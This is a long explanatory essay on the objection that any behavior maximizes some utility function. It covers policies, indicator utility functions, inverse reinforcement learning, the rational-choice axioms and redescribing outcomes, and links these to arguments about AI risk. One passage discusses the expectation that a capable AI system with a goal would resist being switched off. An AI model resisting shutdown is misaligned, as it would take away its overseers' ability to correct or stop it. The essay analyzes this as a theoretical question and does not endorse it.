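# The objection that any behavior maximizes some utility function

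## What does it mean to say that a system maximizes a utility function?

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, or to whole courses of events, with higher numbers for the ones someone prefers. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe how people choose and to argue about how they ought to choose. Researchers in artificial intelligence borrowed the idea, and they often describe an AI system as maximizing a utility function, which means roughly that it acts to get the highest number available. Much of the worry about very capable AI systems is expressed in the same terms. If a system maximizes the wrong function and people can't stop it, they end up with outcomes they don't want.

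For any behavior, whether a chess program's or a stone's, one can write down a utility function that the behavior maximizes. The vacuity objection is that "it maximizes some utility function" is therefore true of everything, and so uninformative unless we add a further condition. Candidates include requiring that utility depend only on outcomes, that the description be short, or that it successfully predict behavior in new situations.

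### Policies, histories and rewards

The usual setting comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. An agent interacts with an environment in discrete steps. At each step it receives an observation (such as a camera image) and takes an action (such as a keystroke or a motor movement). The history is the full sequence of observations and actions so far. A policy is a rule that specifies the agent's action, or the probability of each possible action, in every situation it could face. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a mapping from the current history to a probability distribution over the next action. A policy covers situations that the agent will never meet, so a recording of what the agent did, however long, shows only part of its policy.

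A utility function can score a finished history all at once. A reward function does the scoring step by step: each step earns a number, and the agent's task is to make the total as large as possible. When the agent runs for ever, plain totals tend to come out infinite, which makes them useless for comparing policies. Researchers therefore usually discount. They pick a number γ between 0 and 1, count the first reward in full, multiply the second by γ, the third by γ², and so on:

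r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and a reward at the eleventh step counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

The outcome of an action is often uncertain. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A gamble with an 80% chance of utility 10 and a 20% chance of utility 0 has an expected utility of 8, so an expected-utility maximizer chooses it over a certain utility of 7.

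An optimal policy scores at least as high as every alternative, so several policies can tie for optimal. A uniquely (or strictly) optimal policy scores higher than every alternative. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) draws this standard distinction, and it considers only reward functions that give more reward in some states than in others. Without that restriction, the reward could be the same in every state, and every policy would then be optimal because nothing the agent did would change its score. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. No route brings the mouse any cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other, and a careless behavioral definition will count the mouse as directed toward cheese.

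### Five cells in a row

A toy world makes this easy to check by hand. Five cells lie in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. At each step the agent may step left, stay or step right, but it cannot leave the row, and every move succeeds. Take only the policies that involve no chance and look at nothing but the current cell. The end cells allow two actions each and the middle cells three, which makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 policies. (Policies that take the whole history into account are far more numerous.)

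Three of the 108 policies are useful to compare. The *seeker* steps right until it reaches cell 5 and stays there. The *oscillator* moves to cells 2 and 3 and steps back and forth between them forever. The third policy is random: a die roll fixes the agent's action in each cell once and for all. The rolls might give "stay" in cell 1, "left" in 2, "right" in 3, "right" in 4 and "left" in 5. That agent ends up either staying in cell 1 or moving back and forth between 4 and 5, depending on where it starts. All 108 policies end in one of these two ways, staying in one cell or alternating between two neighboring cells, so the random policy's behavior will not look random to an observer.

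Suppose now that the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends in cell 5 and 0 for every other step, with γ = 0.9. From cell 1, the seeker gets nothing for three steps and then 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. A policy that moves right but steps back out of cell 5 each time it arrives gets about 3.84. The oscillator gets 0. If the agent may start anywhere, the seeker is strictly optimal, because no other policy among the 108 does as well from all five cells. If the agent always starts in cell 3, five other policies tie with the seeker, because they differ from it only in cells 1 and 2, which the agent never visits.

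### Three claims in one word

The statement that the seeker "maximizes time in cell 5" could be a claim about its internal workings, namely that it represents the utility function, works out where each action leads and picks the action with the highest score. Some programs do this. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes two tic-tac-toe players. One runs minimax, an algorithm that searches through the possible continuations on the assumption that both sides play their best. The other looks up its moves in a giant table that covers every position. They play identically, but only the minimax player computes anything that could properly be called maximizing.

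A weaker claim is that the system's behavior fits some utility function, meaning that nothing the system could have done would have scored higher on it. The lookup table passes this test as well as minimax does, and so does a seeker whose whole program is five lines of the form "in cell 1, step right." Economists often mean only this. They can use expected utility theory to predict people's choices, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that a predictive theory may get those choices right without accurately describing the psychology behind them.

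Another claim is that the description tells us something we did not know. Suppose an observer knows that the agent follows one of the 108 policies and has watched it go from cell 1 to cell 3. Those two moves settle what the policy prescribes in cells 1 and 2 and leave 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possibilities. If the observer then learns that the agent maximizes discounted time in cell 5, wherever it starts, only one possibility remains. Learning only that the agent maximizes some utility function would rule out none of the 18.

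Expected utility theory is not always this empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory makes wrong predictions about many real-life choices, which a vacuous theory could not do. Presumably it can fail because economists and psychologists decide in advance what utility depends on (sums of money, for instance), and do not explain away wrong predictions by inventing a taste for whatever the subject chose.

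One of the three claims can be true of a system when another is false. Shah points out that many humans are goal-directed, although their brains contain no explicit goal that they consult when they choose. Conversely, an agent that searches through its options for the one whose name begins with the letter "A" has a measure of goodness and picks the action that does best on it, yet few people would say it has a goal. Shah does think that a system with an explicitly represented utility function would act in a goal-directed way most of the time, since a function has to be fairly simple for a machine to represent it explicitly, and simple functions seem especially likely to produce such behavior. Examining how a system works internally could therefore provide evidence about its goals, but the fact that some utility function fits its behavior does not.

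### The twitching robot

Shah turned this into an objection about AI in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). He was answering a line of thought that runs from rationality to danger. According to a coherence argument, an agent whose choices do not fit expected-utility maximization will do worse by its own lights. A very capable agent would presumably have noticed any such flaw that a human could spot, so people should expect it to look like an expected-utility maximizer, and many people regard expected-utility maximizers as dangerous. The objection takes three lines:

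1. All behavior maximizes some utility function.
2. Not all behavior is goal-directed, that is, behaving as if aimed at bringing something about.
3. So the fact that a system maximizes some utility function does not make it goal-directed.

The opening premise needs only a utility function that equals 1 whenever the system does what its policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. Leike and colleagues had used a similar function weeks earlier to show that if acceptable behavior is possible, some reward function has optimal policies that produce it.

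Shah gives examples of behavior that has no goal: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action starting with "A", and an agent whose policy was set by a random draw for every possible history. The robot just twitches, as if a random number generator were driving its motors. A machine that aimed to twitch as much as possible would have a goal, and perhaps a worrying one, since it would have reason to protect its motors and power supply. If Shah's robot breaks down tomorrow, the twitching stops, and one can write a utility function that assigns its highest value to stopping at that exact moment.

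Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) describes three different sets of preferences that would fit such a creature. It might want to make the right twitch in each detailed situation, whatever follows. It might care about outcomes but want the exact course of events that includes these twitches. Or it might be indifferent between all outcomes, in which case twitching is as good as anything else. Watching the creature twitch will not show which of these is true, or whether it has preferences at all.

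Shah argues that a twitching robot could in principle be superintelligent, because it might contain a model of the world that predicts the future very accurately but has no effect on its motors. This is his reply to the objection that a twitching robot is stupid, while the worry was about superintelligence. He fully agrees that nobody would build such a robot. But then the case for expecting goals depends on what people build, or on how agents come to exist, and no longer on intelligence alone.

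If one instead counts every behavior as goal-directed, including the twitching, then goal-directedness cannot by itself be a reason to expect any risk, because not every behavior puts humanity at grave risk. Grace adds this step in reconstructing the argument.

Grace nevertheless thinks that people take the objection to prove more than it does. It is about what is logically implied, whereas a forecaster cares about what is likely. Even if expected-utility maximization rules out no behavior, pressure toward consistency acts on what is inside a system and could make some behaviors much more likely than others. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. The first couple is happy to sit there; the second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but only the second is likely to drive off once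 the couple resolve their disagreement. This seems right, and it is compatible with what Shah argued. But estimating the probabilities requires knowing something about the system's actual preferences or where they came from, and the statement that it maximizes some utility function doesn't include that information.

### What hangs on the objection

Developers of modern AI systems mostly train them instead of writing in a goal by hand, so they have to work out what a system is pursuing largely from what it does. Leike and colleagues propose learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training an agent to maximize it, partly because anyone who understands the reward function would then know what the agent is optimizing for. Training may fall short, however, and they use the term "reward-result gap" for the difference between the reward function that the developers supplied and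 the one that the agent seems to be optimizing, judging by its policy. The objection applies to this definition because every policy is optimal for many reward functions. The function that an agent seems to be optimizing is therefore not definite until someone specifies which reward functions count as candidates.

Shah observes that when people attribute a goal to an agent, they mean to predict how it will act in circumstances it has not met. If the rules of tic-tac-toe are reversed so that three in a row loses, the minimax player, which looks at the rules before each move, still plays perfectly, while the lookup table loses to any half-competent opponent. Nobody could have told the two apart from a record of their earlier games, however long. Predictions about dangerous AI often concern new circumstances too. For example, people expect a capable system to resist being switched off, though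 its developers may never have observed it in that situation. This expectation makes sense if the system has a goal that it cannot achieve while it is off, even one as simple as fetching the coffee. But if all anyone knows is that the system maximizes some utility function, they cannot predict whether it will resist.

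## How can every policy be optimal for some utility function?

The simplest way to make every policy optimal is to give the same reward c at every step, whatever the agent does. With γ = 0.9, each of the 108 five-cell policies then has a discounted return of c/(1 − 0.9) = 10c from every starting cell, so the seeker, the oscillator and the policy generated by die rolls all tie for best. The same holds in any world where runs never end.

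Researchers encountered this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would make an agent's observed behavior optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterizes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. In each state, taking a different action once and then following the policy must not give a higher expected total reward than following the policy from the start. With finitely many states, this condition is a list of linear inequalities in the rewards. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies them all, because each inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0. Every policy is therefore optimal for that reward, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* also notes.

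Requiring strict optimality would rule out constant rewards, since all policies tie under them. But another construction meets this stricter requirement, which makes the vacuity objection harder to dismiss.

### Paying the agent to follow its policy

The indicator utility function in Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* takes a history h and an action a:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

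For the oscillator, this means a reward of 1 for stepping right in cells 1 and 2 and for stepping left in cells 3, 4 and 5. The other eight possible moves earn nothing. The oscillator therefore gets 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10. The seeker makes the rewarded move only in cells 1 and 2, so it gets 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 if it starts in cell 1 and nothing if it starts in cell 3.

Here are the discounted totals for all three policies when the agent starts in cell 3:

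| Reward function | Seeker | Oscillator | Die-roll policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at every step | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 for each step that ends in cell 5 | 9 | 0 | 4.74 |
| Seeker's indicator function | 10 | 4.74 | 5.74 |
| Oscillator's indicator function | 0 | 10 | 4.26 |
| Die-roll policy's indicator function | 1.9 | 0 | 10 |

In general, the policy receives a reward of 1 at every step, and no step gives more than 1, so no other policy does better. A policy that departs from it at the nth step loses γⁿ⁻¹ there and can't recover the loss, because later rewards are also at most 1.

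Shah writes that any other policy gets less. But if the agent always starts in cell 3, there are ties, as with the seeker. The oscillator never visits cells 1, 4 or 5, so eleven other policies do just as well. If the agent may start anywhere, each of the 108 policies is strictly optimal for its own indicator function.

The proof also doesn't rely on where any action leads. If the floor were slippery, so that a step sometimes left the agent where it was, the oscillator would still earn 10. The seeker would earn less from the reward for time in cell 5, because that reward depends on where its steps take it.

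Ng and Russell responded to degenerate rewards by preferring reward functions under which the policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. For each state, they take the amount the agent would lose by choosing the next-best action once and then returning to the policy, and they add these amounts up. This rules out constant rewards, whose margins are all zero, but it does not obviously favor the reward functions that people would regard as real goals. For the seeker, the reward for time in cell 5 gives margins of 0.729, 0.81, 0.9, 1 and 1 in the five cells, which add up to 4.439. The seeker's indicator function gives a margin of 1 in every cell, for a total of 5, so it is the better explanation by this measure.

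Ng and Russell also propose a penalty on the total size of the rewards. A heavy enough penalty would reverse the result, because the indicator function rewards five different moves, while the reward for time in cell 5 applies to only two. Regardless of the penalty, the method they describe excludes the indicator function by considering only rewards that depend on the state, not by preferring wide margins.

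### Runs that can end early

The simple indicator function can fail if the agent can end the run. Suppose that entering cell 5 ends the run, with no rewards afterwards. Starting from cell 1, the seeker now earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.439 from its own indicator function. Another policy copies the seeker except that it steps left in cell 4. It gets no reward for that step, but it returns to cell 3, where it is rewarded for stepping right again, and it alternates between the two cells forever. Its total is about 6.16, so the seeker is no longer optimal for its own indicator function.

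A co-author of the reward-modeling paper by Leike and colleagues pointed this out in the comments on Shah's post and proposed fixing it by giving no reward at any step after the first departure. The policy that avoids cell 5 then gets a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, which is less than 3.439. The same reasoning works for any policy and any environment. The two policies get the same reward until the first departure, when the original policy gets 1 and the other gets 0. The other policy gets nothing after that, so it can't catch up. Shah had assumed that runs never end, and under that assumption both versions work.

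The repaired function depends on whether the agent has ever departed from the policy, so it can't be written as a reward for the current cell and action alone. Subtracting 1 from every reward instead avoids this problem. Following the policy then earns 0 and departing from it earns −1, so the policy's total is 0, the highest available, and later rewards can't make up for a departure. Subtracting the same amount at every step doesn't change how policies rank if the run never ends, but if the run can end, it removes the agent's reason to prolong it just to collect more reward.

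### Policies that involve chance

Both versions assume that the policy assigns one action to each situation. The die-roll policy does this, and so does Shah's randomly drawn policy, because its actions are drawn in advance. A robot that chooses its action with a fresh random number at every step may act differently in the same situation, so the assumption doesn't hold for it.

Suppose that in cell 3 an agent goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. If the reward for each action equals its probability and the two moves are otherwise equally good, the optimal policy is to always go left. That earns 0.7 on each visit, while the agent that mixes averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

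Other numbers don't help. The expected total from mixing actions is a weighted average of the expected totals from the separate actions, and an average can't be larger than the largest number in it. In a standard decision process, the agent sees the current state, and the odds of what happens next depend only on that state and its action. There, some policy without chance is always optimal, and a random policy is optimal only if the actions it mixes are tied. Scoring whole histories makes no difference, because a history records which action the agent took and not how likely it was to take it. (Randomizing can be strictly better for an agent that cannot tell two situations apart, but a policy that sees the whole history has no such trouble.)

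The best available version of the indicator function therefore assigns 1 to any action the policy might take and 0 to any it never takes. The 70–30 policy is then optimal, but so is always going left, always going right, or tossing a fair coin. Every policy is still optimal for some utility function, which is all the objection's first premise requires. The stronger claim, that every policy is strictly optimal for some utility function, is true only of deterministic policies, and even then only if we ignore differences that never show up in behavior.

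We can get around this by rewarding the randomness itself. The entropy of a policy in a given situation measures how spread out its choices are. It is zero if the policy always picks the same action, and largest if all the actions are equally likely. Entropy regularization adds this quantity to the reward at every step. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method built on this idea as the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning.

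Write π(a|s) for the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, and set the reward for that action to log π(a|s), using natural logarithms. The policy has to have full support, meaning that it gives every available action some chance, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Now let some policy q, possibly a different one, try to earn as much as it can. Its expected reward plus entropy in situation s is

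Σₐ q(a|s) [log π(a|s) − log q(a|s)].

This is never above zero, and it equals zero only if q and π give every action the same probability. The the proof uses the inequality log x ≤ x − 1, which is an equality only at x = 1. If we substitute π(a|s)/q(a|s) for x, multiply by q(a|s) and sum over the actions that q might take, the right-hand side becomes the total probability that π gives to those actions, minus 1, which is at most zero. So π scores zero at every step, and any policy that differs from it in a situation that can arise scores less.

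Suppose an agent steps right from cell 1 with probability 0.75 and stays there with probability 0.25. The rewards for the two actions are log 0.75 = −0.288 and log 0.25 = −1.386. The agent's average reward is −0.562 and its entropy is 0.562, so its score, the sum of the two, is 0. Other policies score lower. Always stepping right has no entropy and scores −0.288. Choosing each action with probability 0.5 raises the entropy to 0.693 but lowers the average reward to −0.837, which gives a score of −0.144.

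Under this objective, constant rewards no longer make every policy optimal, because the entropy bonus differs between policies. In the five-cell world, a constant reward favors a random policy that leans toward the middle, where the agent can randomize over three actions instead of two.

Other rewards work as well as log π(a|s). Given any number v(s) for each state, we can add v(s) − γv(s′) to the reward for a step from s to s′. Over an endless run, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only the v of the starting state, which the agent can't affect, so the new reward function ranks all policies just as the old one did. The same change works for the indicator function and the reward for time in cell 5, so any given policy is optimal for infinitely many reward functions, many of which look nothing like one another. But if someone moves a wall, so that some actions lead to different cells,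 and the reward for each action in each cell stays the same, the added terms may no longer cancel and the reward functions may rank policies differently.

### Where the construction comes from

Shah cites an earlier paper for the indicator function, linking to the bottom of page 6, and adds that he thinks he has seen the idea elsewhere too. The paper is almost certainly the one by Leike and colleagues, whose existence proof starts at the bottom of page 6 and continues onto page 7. A co-author of that paper who commented on Shah's post also thought the link was to their paper.

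Their proof, though, concerns acceptable behavior rather than an arbitrary policy. Leike and colleagues let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves acceptably, and propose a reward that the agent receives every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. H can include histories from many different policies. Shah's claim follows if H contains only the histories that one particular policy could produce. No separate repair for early endings is then needed, because a history that departs from the policy stays outside H whatever the agent does next. Leike and colleagues don't treat the proof as settling much in practice, and they ask whether a learned model of the reward could represent such a function and learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

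The idea is at least seven years older than Shah's post. Tyler (2011) shared the abstract of Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* in an online newsgroup, with a link to the paper. An early version of that paper assigns a utility of 1 to an interaction history if every action in it is the one a given agent would have taken, and 0 otherwise. Dewey had argued that agents maximizing an external reward signal share a characteristic pattern of behavior. He wanted to prove something similar for agents that maximize a utility function over their observations, but explained that he could not, because any agent can be written in that form. Tyler welcomed the proof and said he had already given essentially the same one. The proof seems to have been removed from a later version of the paper. Shah's post also cites *Learning What to Value*, but for a separate argument about agents that tamper with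 their own rewards.

One reader of Dewey's draft called the construction the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function," after the man who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole. He objected that nobody could calculate such a function except in hindsight, and that labeling an action with a 1 plays no part in choosing it. His opponent in the discussion replied that a machine that scores its options and picks the highest-scoring one is a utility maximizer, wherever the scores come from.

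### What the proofs establish

They were arguing about different things, and I think each was right about his own. The construction is sound as an existence proof. For any deterministic policy, there is a utility function that the policy maximizes, and a machine could in principle be built to maximize it. But to score an action, that machine would have to compute what the policy does in the current situation, for instance by running a copy of it. That computation already gives the action to take, so the scoring adds nothing.

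"Only in hindsight" is slightly too strong. Someone with a program's source code can work out its indicator function before the program runs. But they need to know the policy first, because the function is the policy in another notation. In the five-cell world, the oscillator's policy is a list of five moves, and its indicator function is the same list with a 1 beside each move. Mario Martin's lecture slides on inverse reinforcement learning list brevity as an advantage of describing behavior with reward functions, but an indicator function is no shorter than the policy.

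An observer usually sees much less than the whole policy. The agent that has gone from cell 1 to cell 3, for example, could be following any of 18 of the 108 policies. Each of these policies has its own indicator function, and all 18 functions assign the maximum score to the two moves so far. Six of them reward stepping left next, six reward staying in place, and six reward stepping right.

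## Do the axioms of rational choice rule out any behavior?

People seem able to violate the axioms of expected utility theory. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that every policy is optimal for some utility function, because there would be little reason to state an axiom that nobody could violate.

The best-known axioms, published in the 1940s by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, concern an agent's preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 50% chance of an apple, a 20% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a cherry. A guaranteed apple also counts as a lottery.

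- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when each comes mixed with the same chance of Z. Someone who prefers apples to bananas will also prefer a coin toss for an apple or a cherry to a coin toss for a banana or a cherry.
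- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. Nothing is so bad that even the tiniest chance of it spoils a gamble.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Suppose such an agent likes apples best and cherries least, and set their utilities at 1 and 0. If it is indifferent between getting a banana for sure and a 60% chance of an apple (with a cherry otherwise), the banana's utility is 0.6. A lottery with a 50% chance of an apple, a 20% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a cherry then has an expected utility of 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.62, so we can infer without asking that the agent prefers it to a banana.

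In a later comment on his own post, Shah treats the theorem as a result about describing choices compactly. A full record of an agent's choices between N outcomes needs an entry for each of the N(N−1)/2 pairs. If the choices are transitive, one ranking of the outcomes replaces the whole record, so ten outcomes need a list of ten instead of 45 entries. There are infinitely many lotteries over those ten outcomes, and the theorem reduces all the choices between them to ten numbers, though it doesn't limit what those numbers are.

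Utilities are derived from preferences. The philosopher James Dreier points out in *Rational Preference* (1996) that this makes "maximize your expected utility" odd advice, because people who obey the axioms already do so and people who break them have no expected utility function to maximize.

Even transitivity alone looks very restrictive. Without ties, there are eight possible patterns of pairwise choice among three fruits. Six of these fit a ranking and two are cycles. With ten outcomes, there are 2⁴⁵ possible patterns, about 35 trillion, but only 3.6 million rankings, so roughly one pattern in ten million is transitive.

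### Three fruits and three cents

The usual argument for transitivity is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with less than it started with. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent to swap a fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple and pays a cent to swap it for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. Now it has an apple again and is three cents poorer.

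No utility function over fruits fits these choices, because the apple would need a higher number than the banana, the banana a higher one than the cherry, and the cherry a higher one than the apple. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues from self-defeating choices like these in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Shah lists this essay among the works that leave readers thinking such theorems imply goal-directed agents.

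We can still find a utility function that this agent maximizes if we describe the options differently. The agent started with an apple and ended with an apple after having held a cherry and a banana, and it may prefer the second outcome. We could give it a utility of 2 for every trade it has made, minus 1 for every cent it has paid. Keeping the first apple then scores 0, while making all three trades for three cents scores 6 − 3 = 3, so the agent's preferences are no longer circular. Yudkowsky himself grants that logic alone does not prove that all apples have the same utility, since someone may prefer some particular apples to others.

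### Maurice stays at home

Philosophers call this move fine individuation, which means treating outcomes as separate when a coarser description would count them as one. John Broome explained the problem it causes in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), using the example of a man called Maurice.

Maurice chooses home over Rome because cities bore him, Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and mountaineering over home because turning down mountaineering to stay home would be cowardly. His preferences are circular, yet he does not sound irrational. If we split "home" into "home without cowardice" and "home as a coward," we can rank all four options from best to worst: home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, home as a coward.

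But the same trick works for anybody. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives the example of Herb, an investor who wants only a high return. Herb picks Fiat over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen, and Volkswagen over Fiat, because he has strong feelings about which shares are offered together. Although his choices look confused, his preferences are transitive too if "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes. Counting A as two outcomes removes any cycle of the form A over B, B over C, C over A in the same way.

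Redescribing the outcomes can also remove apparent violations of the independence axiom. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a parent has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. The axioms require her to value a coin toss between two equally good outcomes the same as either outcome, so her preference violates them. But it is consistent with the axioms if "gets the treat after a fair toss" counts as a different outcome from "gets the treat because Mother chose."

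Broome was arguing against a view of rationality that goes back to David Hume. A moderate Humean holds that no preference is irrational by itself, and that people are irrational only when they combine preferences that don't fit together. If redescribing the alternatives can make any combination fit, then no combination is irrational either. Broome concluded that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean" (quoted in Mamou 2018, *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*).

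### Who decides which differences count?

Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Equivalently, we can let Maurice draw any distinctions he likes but require him to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in this way. Cowardice is presumably such a difference, because it makes staying at home a worse thing to do. Fiat's being next to Volkswagen on a list is not, because it doesn't make Fiat a worse investment.

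This lets transitivity rule out some behavior again, but someone now has to decide which differences matter, and consistency can't settle that. Filipović tests the rule with another Maurice, who would spend his evening at home watching a documentary about mountains and would feel silly doing so after turning down the real ones. To know whether the silliness makes the evening worse, we have to know whether Maurice may reasonably treat the two evenings as different, which is what we were supposed to learn from the rule.

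Dreier tries to do without a list of approved reasons. If Maurice distinguishes two ways of staying at home, he should be able to compare each of them with everything else, including in pairs that nobody could offer him. One such pair is mountaineering and "home when the alternative was Rome." Maurice can imagine that choice but can't face it, because if mountaineering is on offer, the alternative to home isn't Rome. For his preferences to be transitive, he must prefer home in that comparison, since he ranks it above Rome and Rome above mountaineering. If he never noticed that his preferences form a circle, or noticed but did not care about the difference between the two ways of staying at home, his preferences are irrational.

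So the test is to ask people what they were distinguishing. Filipović objects that Herb could pass it, since he could sincerely report all the imaginary preferences he needs. Mamou's counterexample is Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, loves Rome even more, and gets homesick in Rome only if she knows she could have stayed at home. She doesn't prefer home to the mountains under any description, so she fails the test that Maurice passes, though her reasons seem as good as his. Dreier could reply that the test for Mauricette should distinguish two versions of being in Rome instead of two versions of being at home. That seems fair, but then the questioner has to find out what the agent cares about before knowing which questions to ask.

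Mamou's own answer is that the description should include everything relevant to the agent before anyone applies the axioms. Nobody can then make circular preferences fit the axioms by adding details afterwards. Herb's preferences still fit, though, because he cares a good deal about what Fiat is next to.

Neither Broome's remedy nor Dreier's helps much with the twitching robot. We can't ask it what it was distinguishing, and it is unclear what it would mean for a robot to have good reason to prefer one twitch to another. Watching it wouldn't tell us either. Dreier argues that no behavior could reveal intransitive preferences, because the options in any two choices differ at least in when they were available. Shah later wrote that Dreier's paper contains basically all the technical content of his own post, which was published 22 years after the paper.

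The economist Amartya Sen made a similar charge against his own profession in *Rational Fools* (1977). He argued that people's interests can be defined so that whatever they choose counts as furthering those interests. If a woman gives her savings away, she must have wanted to give more than she wanted to keep. Egoists and altruists then both maximize their own utility, and "people are self-interested" becomes a consequence of the definition rather than a claim about people. Sen allowed one exception, inconsistent choice. Someone who picks x over y and then immediately picks y over x can't be given a preference ordering. Fine individuation removes even that exception, because y on the second occasion can be counted as a different outcome from y on the first.

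### Fixing the outcomes first

An obvious reply is that scientists fix what counts as an outcome. In an online exchange, one critic told Shah that "all behavior can be rationalized as expected-utility maximization" was badly misleading, because it holds only for a trivial notion of outcomes and resources. The critic's example was *E. coli*, a bacterium that swims in search of food on limited energy. If only food found and energy spent count, a bacterium that regularly burned more energy than it needed to reach the same food would fail to maximize expected utility. The prediction that *E. coli* maximizes therefore has content, because a biologist could observe such a failure.

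*Rational choice* defines rationality in a similar way. If an agent's choices allow it to reach an outcome through a series of decisions, that outcome must be one the agent would have chosen directly from everything the series could lead to. The fruit trader's customer ends up with an apple and three cents less, when it could have had an apple and the three cents. Anyone who wants money would keep the three cents if offered both outcomes directly, so the customer's choices are irrational. The abstract describes the resulting constraints as "weak but non-vacuous." But the customer's choices meet the definition if it really does value an apple's history more than three cents.

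Shah agreed with most of this. He wrote that for a particular system, it is often easy and obvious what to count as a resource, and that the theorems then tell us something. But he objected to inferring danger from intelligence alone. He asked readers to imagine a universe without chance, where an AI can predict everything perfectly. Most of the axioms are about probabilities, so they don't constrain the AI there, and the rest require roughly that its preferences be transitive. Anyone who thinks such an AI would still be dangerous must have a reason other than the axioms.

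The critic also argued that the objection weakens once we know what a system would do in every situation, including those that never arise. Shah accepted that expected-utility maximization is not vacuous in that case, but he thought his conclusion about AI risk still held.

His concession, taken literally, went too far. The indicator function fits a policy even in situations that never arise. Counterfactual choices can show that an agent violates the axioms only if the same outcome appears in more than one of them. Three hypothetical choices are enough to reveal circular preferences among the fruits if an apple counts as the same outcome each time, but no number of choices will reveal them if each apple is distinguished by its history and the available alternatives. The axioms therefore get their content from the fixed list of outcomes, and knowing the counterfactual choices lets us check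 the axioms without waiting for the right situations to arise.

*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), a blog post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, reaches a similar verdict on the dispute between Shah and Yudkowsky. Ngo thought Shah was broadly correct but that the issue was more complex than Shah had suggested. He later added that he stood by the main point but was no longer confident in his definitions.

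### Is there a theorem at all?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to an earlier step in the coherence argument. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he collects passages in which writers on AI safety claim that an agent must either act like an expected-utility maximizer or pursue dominated strategies, and he argues that no theorem establishes this. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

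Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern agents that accept bets guaranteeing a loss because their degrees of belief are inconsistent, but these arguments constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley thinks advanced agents could do without the completeness axiom. Suppose that someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg should make her prefer it. If she still can't choose, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap: she doesn't prefer either one, and she isn't indifferent. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, cautions that such cases don't by themselves show that completeness fails. One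 could keep completeness, call her indifferent, and conclude that her preferences are not transitive. Thornley's reading therefore needs a separate reason for keeping transitivity.

A gap allows a money pump, but her preferences don't force her to complete it. She may swap the egg for the album, since she doesn't prefer the egg. She may then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since she doesn't prefer the album to that either. She would then have lost a dollar for nothing. To prevent this, Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Under this policy, once she has given up the egg, she refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album.

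If her strict preferences are transitive, and she knows which trades are coming and can reason backward from them, this policy never makes her act against a preference. She would have given up the egg only if she could still get something no worse. Thornley notes that the money pumps for the other three axioms in the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book assume completeness, so they don't show that she can be exploited either. This argument shows that advanced agents could have preferential gaps without being exploited, not that they will have them.

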